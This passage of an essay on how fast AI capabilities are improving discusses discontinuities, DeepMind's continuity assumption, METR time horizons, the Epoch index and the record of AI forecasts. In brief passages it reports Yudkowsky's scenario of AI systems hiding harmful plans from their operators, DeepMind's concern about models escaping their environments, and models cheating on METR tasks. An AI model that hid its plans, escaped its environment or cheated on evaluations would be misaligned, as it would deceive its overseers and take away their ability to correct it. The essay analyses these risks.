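Here λ measures how much extra research effort speeds up progress, and β measures how much harder progress gets as software improves. If λ ÷ β is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last. The best data, from computer chess, give a ratio of 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15. At that ratio, if β is 1, each doubling takes about 12% longer than the last. Estimates for several other kinds of software have a median above 1, but the data are too weak to rule out a value below 1. The model also leaves out the need for experiments, which would slow the loop, and growth in computing power, which would speed it up.

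Yudkowsky's analogy of a nuclear pile shows why a small difference could matter. If each neutron produces 0.999 new ones on average, the reaction shrinks to about a thousandth of its starting strength after 7,000 generations. At 1.001, it grows about a thousandfold over the same period. The slope changes from decline to growth, but the number of neutrons never jumps. Christiano replied that if one system could improve itself explosively in a day, another system years earlier could have done so in a month, so the slower explosion would have come first.

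*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) argues that anyone who predicts an extremely fast takeoff faces a dilemma. If the remaining problems are easy, random trial and error also makes progress, and greater intelligence speeds up progress by a factor of only 1.8 in the paper's simulation. If the problems are hard and uncertain enough for intelligence to help greatly, solving them takes many experiments, which are slow in the physical world. The dilemma matters less in fields such as mathematics, where a computer can check the result.

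Economists also disagree about speed. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, argue that tasks AI can't yet do will restrain growth. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) notes that growth reaches only 13% a year by 2040 even in Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario, and expects at least 30% because it expects automation to come sooner. Either rate would be a huge change of slope, but growth could reach it without a jump.

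### DeepMind's approximate continuity assumption

Shah and colleagues use the distinction between a jump and a change of slope in DeepMind's safety approach. They assume that general AI capabilities will grow fairly smoothly and predictably with computing power, research effort and data, without large jumps relative to those inputs, but they don't assume the same about progress over time.

Suppose a company increases its inputs a hundredfold in a month, and its AI improves as much as it normally would from an increase of that size. A chart of the AI's capabilities by date would show a jump, but the assumption would still hold. It would fail if a small increase in inputs produced the same improvement. Shah and colleagues say there is a significant chance of a large jump over time if AI automates AI research. They don't count this as violating the assumption, because the automated researchers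 are an increase in research effort.

The assumption allows some surprises, as long as they are rare enough to deal with at reasonable cost, don't take a model from completely unable to do a task to reliably able in one step, and are limited to narrow abilities. For example, a model that suddenly became good at one kind of hacking might still lack other skills needed for an attack.

DeepMind offers four kinds of support for its assumption that AI progress will be continuous, and the first is the outside view. It cites AI Impacts' search for historical jumps and Grace's conclusion that their base rate is low, especially in fields where people are working hard on the thing being measured. None of AI Impacts' few measures of product performance had a large jump, which fits this conclusion. However, the base rate concerns progress per year, while DeepMind's assumption concerns progress per unit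 of input, so a jump caused by a surge in spending would count against continuity in AI Impacts' collection but not in DeepMind's plan.

A bigger problem is that AI has been improving too fast for the jumps DeepMind cares about to show up on AI Impacts' scale. Shah and colleagues report that the computing power used in the largest training runs grew about fourfold a year, while better algorithms halved the amount needed for the same performance every eight months. Together, these increased "effective compute", a measure that combines computing power with the quality of algorithms, about 11-fold a year. At that rate, a jump equal to ten years of progress would multiply effective compute more than ten billion times.

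In Davidson's takeoff model for Open Philanthropy, going from 20% to full automation takes a median of about 10,000 times as much effective compute, according to Shah and colleagues. That is less than four years of progress at the recent rate. A single new model that covered that distance would be a disaster for DeepMind's plan, but AI Impacts wouldn't count it as even a moderate discontinuity, because the jump would be less than ten years of progress. The rarity of ten-year jumps in other technologies is therefore weak evidence about how likely such a model is.

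DeepMind's evidence from AI itself is more relevant. One study predicted a model's average error on 17 tasks to within a percentage point, using a twentieth of that model's computing power. Another predicted scores on broad tests after a tenfold increase in computing power, but was off by up to 20 points, which is a large error for a safety plan.

Performance on individual tasks is less predictable. Shah and colleagues searched for cases in which a model went from guessing to more than 90% correct in one step and found only a few, such as GPT-3 on a set of math word problems. In the two examples they describe, computing power increased roughly tenfold or more. Some apparent jumps come from the scoring. If an answer has 20 parts and a model gets each right 90% of the time, all 20 will be right only 12% of the time. At 99% per part, the whole answer will be right 82% of the time. But Shah and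 colleagues acknowledge that a smoother score doesn't remove the problem, because users often need the whole answer to be right.

Finally, they consider specific ways a jump could happen, such as thresholds, and find them unlikely. They don't rule out a radically new training method, but say a large enough change in how people build AI would force them to rethink their approach anyway.

The assumption lets DeepMind test its safety methods on today's models and correct mistakes as capabilities grow. It also lets the company prepare for foreseeable abilities, for instance by securing the environments where models run before any model can escape. Without the assumption, DeepMind would learn much less about the next model from tests on the current one, and would need far wider safety margins. Shah and colleagues say that if progress became completely unpredictable, adequate protection would be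 economically infeasible.

### Whether gradual progress leaves time to react

Progress can be smooth and still too fast for the people who need to respond. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes this as a gap between what AI can do and what people can control. If capability rises by ten units a year and control by eight, the gap widens by two units a year without any jump. The paper cautions that a widening gap doesn't prove control is inadequate, because that also depends on how large the gap becomes.

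Even if DeepMind's condition about inputs holds, human reviewers will have only months to do their work if automated research compresses years of progress into months. Shah and colleagues therefore expect AI to do much of the safety work too, so that safety effort can grow along with capabilities effort. This helps only if that AI is good at the work and trustworthy.

Economic statistics might not give much warning either. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* points out that AI could grow steadily but remain too small a part of the economy to matter until just before it becomes transformative. Suppose AI accounts for 0.1% of world output and grows tenfold each year while everything else stands still. Over four years, total output would go from 100 to about 101, 110, 200 and then 1,100. The first one-year doubling begins when output is up only about 12%, so no four-year doubling comes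 before it. Christiano's definition would call this a fast takeoff, even though AI's growth rate never changed.

People may also pay less attention to a danger that builds slowly. *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes* compares AI with the first nuclear test and the particle collider at CERN, each of which had a clear moment when a feared disaster might happen. Its guess is that researchers would examine such a threshold carefully but might take many small steps without evaluating each one. Yudkowsky made a related point about Covid in 2021. The pandemic came in fairly predictable waves, yet rich countries didn't rush to build more vaccine factories once they had most of their own doses.

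The main reply is that gradual progress at least provides warnings. If Christiano is right, weaker AI will have changed the world dramatically before the most dangerous systems exist, so governments and companies won't be making their first decisions about powerful AI at the last moment. Shah and colleagues add that when a company releases models step by step, users are likely to discover abilities that the company missed.

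Yudkowsky accepts that there would be early signs but expects people to misread them. He thinks that before an AI can hide harmful plans well, a weaker one will avoid some of the actions its operators would object to, and the operators will probably mistake this for good behavior. Researchers who know about this possibility can test whether the weaker system is doing this while they can still correct it. If the first AI capable of hiding harmful plans well arrived through a jump, there would be no weaker system to test.

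## Whether measured AI progress has jumped

AI Impacts counts a jump when a single advance puts a measure ten years ahead of its trend. No AI system has done this for a general measure of AI ability. The number of solved conjectures did jump, but its earlier trend reflected slow human work. General measures of AI ability are rising faster than before, so fast that a ten-year jump would now have to be proportionally far larger than the jump from TNT to the atomic bomb.

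### Chess, image recognition and GPT-3

Both AI trends in AI Impacts' collection were smooth by this standard. The ratings of the best chess programs had no ten-year jump between 1984 and 2018. In 2012 AlexNet, the neural network that led most of the field to take up deep learning, cut the error rate in the main image-recognition contest from about 26% to 16%. The winning error rate had fallen only about two percentage points the year before, so AlexNet was a few years ahead of trend. But the contest began in 2010, so that trend is based on only two earlier results.

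GPT-3 was more controversial. Sempere thought in 2020 that it might have been a jump. Rohin Shah, later the first author of DeepMind's safety plans, was among those who disagreed. They pointed out that language models had been improving predictably as they grew. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 160 times as much computing power to train GPT-3 as GPT-2, so a big improvement was to be expected. This is a good argument that GPT-3 wasn't a jump relative to its inputs, but it could still have been a jump relative to the trend over time.

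### The length of task that AI can complete

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures progress by the length of the tasks that AI can do. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that the model completes half the time. METR pays skilled people to do most of the tasks, gives the same tasks to the model, and fits this curve:

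chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

Here t is how long the task takes a human, h is the time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%. If β is 1, a task twice as long as the horizon has a 33% chance.

The time horizon measures task length by how long people take, not how long the AI works, which is usually several times less. The tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear goals that a computer can check. The human times are those of someone new to the project. A model's success rate also varies among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean an even chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about another third, and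 had mixed results on the rest.

GPT-2's horizon was about two seconds, and GPT-4's was about five minutes. In 2025, METR originally estimated that the horizon had doubled every seven months since 2019. METR (2026) added more long tasks in January 2026. The estimated doubling time for the whole period barely changed, at 196 days, but the estimate for the period since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

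The next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came on 20 November and warned that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, now have a time horizon of about a working week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months.

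On the same measure, a close relative of GPT-3 has a horizon of about nine seconds, roughly two doublings above GPT-2. At seven months per doubling, that is a little over a year of progress, and the two releases were about 15 months apart. So GPT-3 looks roughly on trend, although the estimate for GPT-2 is very imprecise and METR used both models to fit the trend.

The measurements for recent models are also imprecise. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon was 4.8 hours, with a range from under two hours to over 20. By May 2026, METR was warning that its tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. With so few long tasks, a model that could do a month's work might have scored much like one that could do three days' work, so a jump could have gone unnoticed. Cheating, by contrast, can make models look more capable than they are. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, reviewers threw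 out at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours.

### One scale for many benchmarks

Most AI benchmarks are useful for only a year or two before models get nearly everything right. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 38 of them into a single scale, which Epoch AI now updates as the Epoch Capabilities Index. They gave each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, and chose the values that best reproduced 1,324 actual scores:

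score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Two models that were never run on the same benchmark can still be compared if other models' results link their benchmarks, much as chess ratings can rank players who have never met. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 points and GPT-5 at 150.

A single capability score can't reflect every difference in skill. Claude models, for instance, are better at programming and worse at tasks involving images than their overall score predicts. But the score matches METR's time horizon fairly well. Ho and colleagues found that it accounts for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, so when the score rises steadily, the time horizon doubles at a steady rate.

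In its latest analysis, with data up to 1 September 2026, Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen in a straight line by 14 points a year since September 2024. That month OpenAI released its first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Non-reasoning models had been gaining 6 points a year.

The 13 reasoning models that set records stayed close to the new line. OpenAI's o1 was the furthest above it, by 1.7 points, or about six weeks of progress. The record has risen in many small steps. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, and that the typical leader stayed on top for about seven weeks. Even GPT-4, which had led for about a year, was only about half a year above the line for non-reasoning models.

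### A bend or a small jump in 2024

Epoch AI first reported a change of slope using 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025. It fitted two connected straight lines to the index scores of the models that had set records, trying 5,000 possible dates for the bend. The best fit put the bend at 8 April 2024. The index rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 points a year afterward, almost twice as fast.

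The speedup is more certain than its size or date. The bent line scored better than a straight one in 80% to 90% of resampled versions of the data, depending on how heavily the test penalized the bent line's extra complexity. Estimates of the speedup ranged from 1.3 to 3.1 times, and estimates of its date ranged from March 2023 to August 2024.

Ho and colleagues had found nearly the same bend, with a speedup of 1.95 times. They also tested this kind of method on synthetic data in which they knew whether progress had sped up. With moderate noise, it detected a doubling of the pace within two or three months. But it also gave false positives in 38% of cases without a speedup, and in up to 54% under the worst conditions. An apparent speedup in current models should therefore prompt a closer look, but isn't enough to establish that progress has sped up.

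Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) compared eight possible curves on four measures by fitting each curve to early data and checking how well it predicted later models. Progress had sped up on three of the measures: the general index, METR's time horizon and a set of mathematics tests. A separate straight line for reasoning models described all three best, with a one-time jump followed by progress two to three times as fast as before. Several smoothly accelerating curves did almost as well, so the data can't show exactly how progress sped up.

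The fourth measure, a set of unusual machine-learning problems called WeirdML, showed no speedup. Models get only five attempts and no outside tools, a setup that companies haven't focused on in training. WeirdML also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models. The other three measures rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers and companies can easily train models to get more of them right. Progress at other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

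The bend in April and the jump in September describe much the same data. If we extend Epoch AI's line for reasoning models backward, it meets the line for other models in February 2024, seven months before the first reasoning model existed. A method that doesn't allow jumps has to start the bend early to match the higher scores that came later.

The two lines also let us estimate the size of the jump. In mid-September 2024, the line for reasoning models was at 137.3 points and the old line was at 132.6. The gap equals about nine months of progress at the old rate, less than a tenth of what AI Impacts requires for a moderate discontinuity. The steeper slope has since added more to the gap than the initial jump did. By June 2026, when Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5, the old line would have reached about 144. That lead is still less than three years of progress at the old rate.

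### The plateau that didn't come

Some researchers read the same data as a sign that progress would soon slow. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted METR's time horizons to an S-shaped curve, which looks exponential at first, then straightens and levels off. In their fit, growth had already begun to slow on 6 June 2025.

To explain this, they proposed a second model in which a system's ability is the product of two S-curves, one for the basic language model and one for reasoning. In this model, basic ability began to level off in late 2024, just as reasoning became the main source of gains. They proved that several S-curves multiplied together can look exponential until the last one flattens, so a long exponential trend may depend on a new breakthrough each time gains from the last one run out. They estimated that gains from reasoning would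 start to slow in June 2026. The model's forecast stayed close to METR's trend until about July 2026 and then leveled off.

The first curve fails clearly. An S-curve starts to slow at half its final height. METR put o3, released in April 2025, at 91 minutes and Grok 4, released in July, at 110, so a curve that began slowing around then must have had a ceiling of a little over three hours, about a twelfth of a working week. Claude Opus 4.5, which Ge and colleagues didn't include, passed that ceiling in November 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026.

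The second model did better for a while. At the end of August 2026, Claude Fable 5 still held the record on Epoch AI's index, but the trend had reached about 165 points, which put the record two months behind trend. Newer models then took the top places on the index, and according to Faisal's account, METR found no break in the exponential growth of the time horizon. Both findings are evidence against reading the lag as the start of a plateau.

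Ge and colleagues said they were offering a plausible alternative, not a rigorous forecast. Their warning about breakthroughs is harder to test than their curves, because anyone can attribute continued progress to a new breakthrough. But their evidence for the S-curve was weak from the start. They judged the fit by errors in minutes, which gives the newest models almost all the weight, while METR used logarithms, which treat an error of a given percentage the same in 2019 as in 2025. METR has also objected that when a trend hasn't visibly slowed, small changes in the data can produce very different ceilings.

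### Seven months ahead at hacking

The most striking recent candidate for a jump is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released only to selected organizations in April 2026 because of its hacking ability. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into an index like Epoch's general one. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% range: 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

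These benchmarks mostly test whether a model can exploit a known software flaw, for instance to run any code on someone else's computer. Mythos Preview often could, which earlier models rarely managed. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, also found a step up, though performance was already rising rapidly. Two years earlier, the best models could barely complete beginners' exercises, whereas Mythos Preview could carry out multi-stage attacks that would take professionals days.

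It is less clear that Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) counts about 1,500 serious flaws disclosed by 21 large organizations in June, more than three and a half times the highest monthly figure before Mythos. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in free use of its models, so they were also searching much harder. As with the solved conjectures, a count can jump because a somewhat better system makes far more attempts. In the code of curl, a widely used program that people had already checked with other AI tools, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

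Seven months is negligible on AI Impacts' scale, and so is the upper estimate of 13. Anthropic nevertheless considered the model too dangerous to release widely. Epoch AI agreed that general access would probably force software makers to fix flaws much faster. In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, Rob Wiblin points out that a straight line on a graph doesn't rule out a huge jump in practical effects.

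### A second change of slope at Anthropic

Progress in Anthropic's models may have sped up again since late 2025. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, a period mostly after the 2024 speedup. For the assessment, a small team spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees.

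Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that progress on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When models from all companies were included, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that the benchmarks might have understated the capabilities of Anthropic's earlier models, or that Anthropic might tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

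METR attributed perhaps 80% of the current speedup to AI helping with the research. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the team was confident that faster growth in computing power wasn't the explanation. If that is right, measurements have begun to show the feedback that theorists have argued about for years, in which AI speeds up AI research. In a separate test before release, METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, but thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research and development.

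Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the evidence could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose the cuts. METR also warned that much of the removed evidence could be interpreted in several ways.

Epoch AI's public index offers a partial check for the industry as a whole. The highest score on it rose by about 13 points a year from September 2024 to October 2025, then by 18 a year until June 2026. This speedup of 1.4 times matches METR's figure for all companies, but it is exaggerated because the second period starts from GPT-5 Pro, the record holder furthest below the trend line. If the second period is extended to the end of August, with no new record over the summer, the rate falls to about 13.5 points a year and the speedup almost disappears.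 The evidence for a second change of slope therefore comes mainly from Anthropic's own models.

Even if Anthropic kept up twice its old pace, it would need ten years to get ten years ahead of the old trend.

### How big a ten-year jump would be

If a measure doubles at a steady rate, a jump worth a given number of years multiplies it by:

2^(12 × years ÷ months per doubling)

Ten years at one doubling every seven months is a factor of 2^17.1, or about 145,000. The table shows what a jump of that size would mean for a model that could previously do a week's work, counting 50 working weeks as a year.

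| Doubling time | Growth per year | Ten-year jump | New time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 3.3 times | 145,000 times | 2,900 years of work |
| 131 days | 6.9 times | 250 million times | 5 million years of work |
| 3.6 months | 10 times | 11 billion times | more than 200 million years of work |

METR could never measure such horizons, because nobody could do the tasks. A ten-year jump would be equally implausible on the Epoch index. At 14 points a year, it would be 140 points, almost four times the rise from GPT-4 to Claude Fable 5.

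If a single release took AI from tasks that need a week to tasks that need a year, companies could hand over whole projects that they had been supervising in weekly pieces, with hardly any time to prepare. But AI Impacts wouldn't count this 50-fold increase in the time horizon as even a moderate discontinuity, because it equals only 3.3 years of progress at a seven-month doubling time, or 1.7 years at 3.6 months. A leap as large as the one from TNT to the first nuclear weapons, about 2,250-fold, would equal six and a half years of progress at the seven-month doubling time.

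The absence of a ten-year jump in AI is almost no evidence that AI progress won't be disruptive, because such a jump would be absent in nearly any future that people worry about. The small deviations that did occur are more informative. The best reasoning models have stayed within about two months of their trend line, so forecasts of the score have been good, at least over short periods.

Forecasting what a score means for the world is much harder. Mythos Preview had larger effects than seven months of progress might suggest, but models can also be less useful than their high scores suggest. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's staff. None of the models, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's index, met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

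### Years, doublings and ordinary variation

For a fast technology, it is more useful to compare a jump with the time remaining than with a fixed number of years, such as AI Impacts' ten-year threshold. Measuring jumps in years is reasonable because people need time to prepare, and a jump worth 1.7 years takes away 1.7 years of warning, whatever the technology. But the ten-year threshold makes sense only if the goal is decades away. If the trend would have reached some dangerous ability in two years, a jump of 1.7 years removes most of the time left.

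Doublings measure the size of a change. The *Great Eastern* was a jump of 2.6 doublings in volume, and the first nuclear weapons were a jump of about 11 doublings in explosive power. A ten-year jump in the time horizon would be 17 doublings at the slower rate. Doublings make slow and fast technologies easier to compare, but they only work for measures with a meaningful zero. The Epoch index doesn't have one, so an AI that scores 160 isn't twice as capable as one that scores 80. Doublings also don't show how surprising a change should have been, since a doubling in a year would be much faster than expected for ships but slower than expected for AI.

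We can measure how surprising a jump is by comparing it with how much progress usually varies from year to year, as Farmer and Lafond did for costs. We can do this roughly for AI with METR's data. Between the end of 2019 and the end of 2025, the longest time horizon grew by 1.9, 0, 2.0, 3.8, 2.2 and 2.9 doublings in successive years. The average is 2.1 doublings a year and the standard deviation is about 1.3. One standard deviation is therefore about 0.6 years of average progress, close to the half-year for transistors.

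The next table applies all three units to a tenfold improvement beyond what the trend predicted.

| Measure | Usual pace | Years of progress | Doublings | Multiples of usual yearly variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price of solar modules | 10% cheaper a year | 22 | 3.3 | 15 |
| Cost of DNA sequencing | 57% cheaper a year | 2.7 | 3.3 | 2.7 |
| AI time horizon, 2019–2025 | 2.1 doublings a year | 1.6 | 3.3 | 2.6 |

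A tenfold leap would be a moderate discontinuity for solar modules and wouldn't count at all for the other two. The ten-year threshold is also much stricter for AI relative to the usual yearly variation, since ten years of progress is about 7 times that variation for solar modules and about 17 times for the time horizon. A threshold of three times the usual variation would require a roughly 14-fold leap in the time horizon, or 1.8 years of progress. A model that went from a week's work to three months' work in one step would nearly meet that threshold.

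This unit also has weaknesses. There are only six yearly changes, and much of their variation comes from one exceptional year, 2023, when GPT-4 came out. Past jumps make later ones look more ordinary. On a very smooth trend, a trivial deviation can instead look extraordinary. The record-setting reasoning models typically score within about a month of the Epoch index's trend line, so a model four months ahead would be about four times the usual distance from it, even if its users barely noticed.

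## How forecasts have fared and what a base rate still adds

Forecasters can predict AI progress by extending recent measurements, starting from the history of other technologies, or breaking the goal into steps and estimating each one. AI has advanced fast enough that many of their predictions could be tested early. Most of these predicted slower progress than occurred, but it is hard to tell whether using base rates caused the error.

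### Eighteen months of forecasts

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared AI forecasts from the previous 18 months with what happened. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, and the general public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic. Todd thinks that when they predicted something within six months, expecting it in six to 18 months would have worked pretty well.

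The table includes some of Todd's own forecasts, which he made after joining a forecasting panel called LEAP in August 2025.

| Measure | Forecaster | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Todd | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
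| Length of task at which AI succeeds 80% of the time | Most forecasters | 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters | 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| AI solves an open mathematics problem such as a Millennium Prize problem | AI researchers (median) | About 2054 | September 2026 |

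Todd didn't expect AI to score in the nineties on FrontierMath until about 2030, but it did so more than three years earlier. He also gave AI only a 7% chance of solving a major open mathematics problem by the end of 2027. Yet he was more optimistic than most people. His forecast for LiveCodeBench Pro was well above the averages for experts, superforecasters and the public, so most of them missed by even more than he did. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people who foresaw the progress in mathematics, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

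Forecasts of the wider economy did better. Most forecasters expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and Todd finds none. His own median forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026 may turn out too high.

People who expected extremely fast progress were also wrong. In 2025, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published AI 2027, a scenario in which AI automates AI research and becomes superintelligent within about three years. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as in the scenario, an estimate Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised to about 75%. But revenue was higher than even AI 2027 predicted. The scenario had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

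AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) seems to contradict Todd. Of the five high-profile predictions it had settled by September 2026, only the prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad came true. The other four were too early, including Elon Musk's prediction of AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025. However, the site picks the most prominent predictions, and five is a small sample. It also counts a prediction as wrong if it comes true a few months late, which Todd would treat as a small error.

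Todd's results are weaker evidence about forecasting methods than the number of misses suggests, because a single speed-up in AI progress would tend to make forecasts of mathematics, programming and revenue all too low. If the same methods were tested over a period when AI progress slowed down, the most cautious forecasters might do best.

### Base rates or slow trends

The evidence doesn't show that base rates caused the superforecasters' errors. Superforecasters often start from base rates, but Todd doesn't report how these ones reached their numbers. The public did about as badly, probably without calculating many base rates.

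The mathematics survey is also ambiguous. Six Millennium Prize problems were open when researchers answered it in December 2024. Bergal found a half-life of 117 years for conjectures, which would give people an even chance of solving at least one of the six by the middle of 2044. A respondent could easily have arrived at 2054 by starting from this date and doubting that AI would match human mathematicians, or by simply guessing.

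Todd explains his errors by saying that in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. If the length of task AI can do doubles every four months on the fast trend and every seven on the slow one, then over 16 months it grows 16-fold on the fast trend and about fivefold on the slow one. A forecast halfway between the two, measured in doublings, would be about ninefold growth. Expecting an unusually fast period to fade is a kind of outside view, so relying on history contributed to Todd's errors, but he was also choosing between two measured trends.

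He also misread some of the benchmarks. When scores are low and rising exponentially, a rise from 2% to 4% is equivalent to one from 10% to 20%, because both are doublings, but it is easy to expect a score of 10% to rise only to 12%. By the end of 2025 he had corrected both mistakes, and his forecasts became more accurate.

Other people who followed the measurements closely made similar errors. *METR Time Horizons* noted that the time horizon was growing tenfold a year but expected growth to slow in 2026 or 2027, once training by trial and error used a sizable share of computing power. In November 2026, the time horizon was still growing at about the same rate. Planned Obsolescence's *i underestimated ai capabilities again* (2026) describes predictions that a METR researcher made on 14 January for the rest of the year. By February, the software engineering predictions already seemed much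 too conservative.

### Ten steps and a 0.4% chance

Another way to forecast AGI is to list everything that has to happen first and estimate the chance of each step, assuming the earlier steps have succeeded. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) did this in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* for AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. They also required the AI to be in use on a large scale and to do physical work, so their goal is harder to reach than AGI as Davidson defines it.

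| What has to happen by 2043 | Chance |
|---|---|
| People invent the necessary algorithms | 60% |
| AI learns new skills faster than people do | 40% |
| Running it costs under $25 an hour for the work of one person | 16% |
| Cheap, capable robots are available at scale | 60% |
| Production of chips and electricity grows enormously | 46% |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% |
| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% |
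| Wars don't derail progress | 70% |
| Pandemics don't derail progress | 90% |
| Severe depressions don't derail progress | 95% |
| **All ten** | **0.4%** |

The lowest figure is for the cost of running AGI. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate that current hardware is about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than a brain, and expect it to improve by no more than about 100 times in 15 years. AGI would therefore have to use much less computation than a brain. The figure for depressions comes from a base rate. If a severe depression happens once every 200 years, there is about a 10% chance of one in 20 years. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders assume that half of these depressions would delay AGI, which gives a 5% chance of a delay.

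The steps may not be independent. A breakthrough in algorithms, for example, could also make AI cheaper to run and robots easier to build. Multiplying the chances is still valid as long as each estimate takes the earlier successes fully into account, and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say theirs do. They expect companies in a world close to AGI to build chip factories much faster than today, but they also expect a higher risk of war and strict regulation.

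It is easy to adjust too little, though. Suppose we don't know whether AGI is easy, so that each of ten steps has a 90% chance, or hard, so that each has a 30% chance. If both are equally likely, each step has a 60% chance when considered alone, and multiplying ten of these gives 0.6%. The correct answer is:

½ × 0.9^10 + ½ × 0.3^10 = 17%

The answer is almost 30 times higher because each success is evidence that AGI is easy. The chance that the next step succeeds rises from 60% to 75% after one success and to 84% after two. An estimate that left out this effect would be far too low, even if the probability given to each step looked reasonable by itself.

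Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also considered whether AGI could arrive by a route that avoids some of their steps, and argued that the steps are too general to depend on a particular route. The need for chips and electricity would be hard to avoid, but AI could change society enormously without cheap robots.

The rapid progress since 2023 affects some steps more than others. If we treat the first three as certain, the chance of completing the remaining seven is still only 10%. Someone who thinks AI will soon match people at all office work could still think the outcome Allyn-Feuer and Sanders describe is unlikely, because it also depends on robots, factories, regulation and war.

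### Doubts about using history at all

Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, question whether anyone can reliably make long-range forecasts of this kind. They argue that people disagree about AI's future mainly because they hold different beliefs about how technology and history develop, and that science can't settle which are right.

A forecaster can go badly wrong by trusting one curve. In the 1900s, the historian Henry Adams noticed that coal extraction had been doubling regularly, proposed a general law of acceleration, and predicted that progress would become practically vertical by 2025. The forecaster Theodore Modis expected growth to level off. In 2005 he fitted an S-curve to internet use and predicted that it would settle at about 72%, but in the United States it is now around 92% and still rising. Modis has also argued for years with the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who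 expects exponential progress to continue until people merge with AI in the 2040s. Kurzweil replies that they only disagree about when the S-curves will flatten.

Fisher and Severini are right that more data on past technologies won't fully resolve such disputes. Their criticism also applies to base rates, because someone has to decide which past technologies resemble AI. But they ask too much when they require anyone who expects AGI soon to show that technology will keep growing exponentially. If a measured trend puts AI two years from some goal, the trend only has to last two more years.

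People who give up on forecasting still need forecasts. A government has to decide whether to prepare for AGI in the next decade, and if it does nothing, it is acting as if AGI were unlikely. The economist Daron Acemoglu, one of the skeptics Fisher and Severini discuss, still estimates AI's economic effects, but only ten years ahead.

### New forecasts for 2027 and 2028

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that several AI Futures Project forecasters moved their dates much closer in November 2026. They all now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. A company would rather rely on such an AI alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. The forecasters also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

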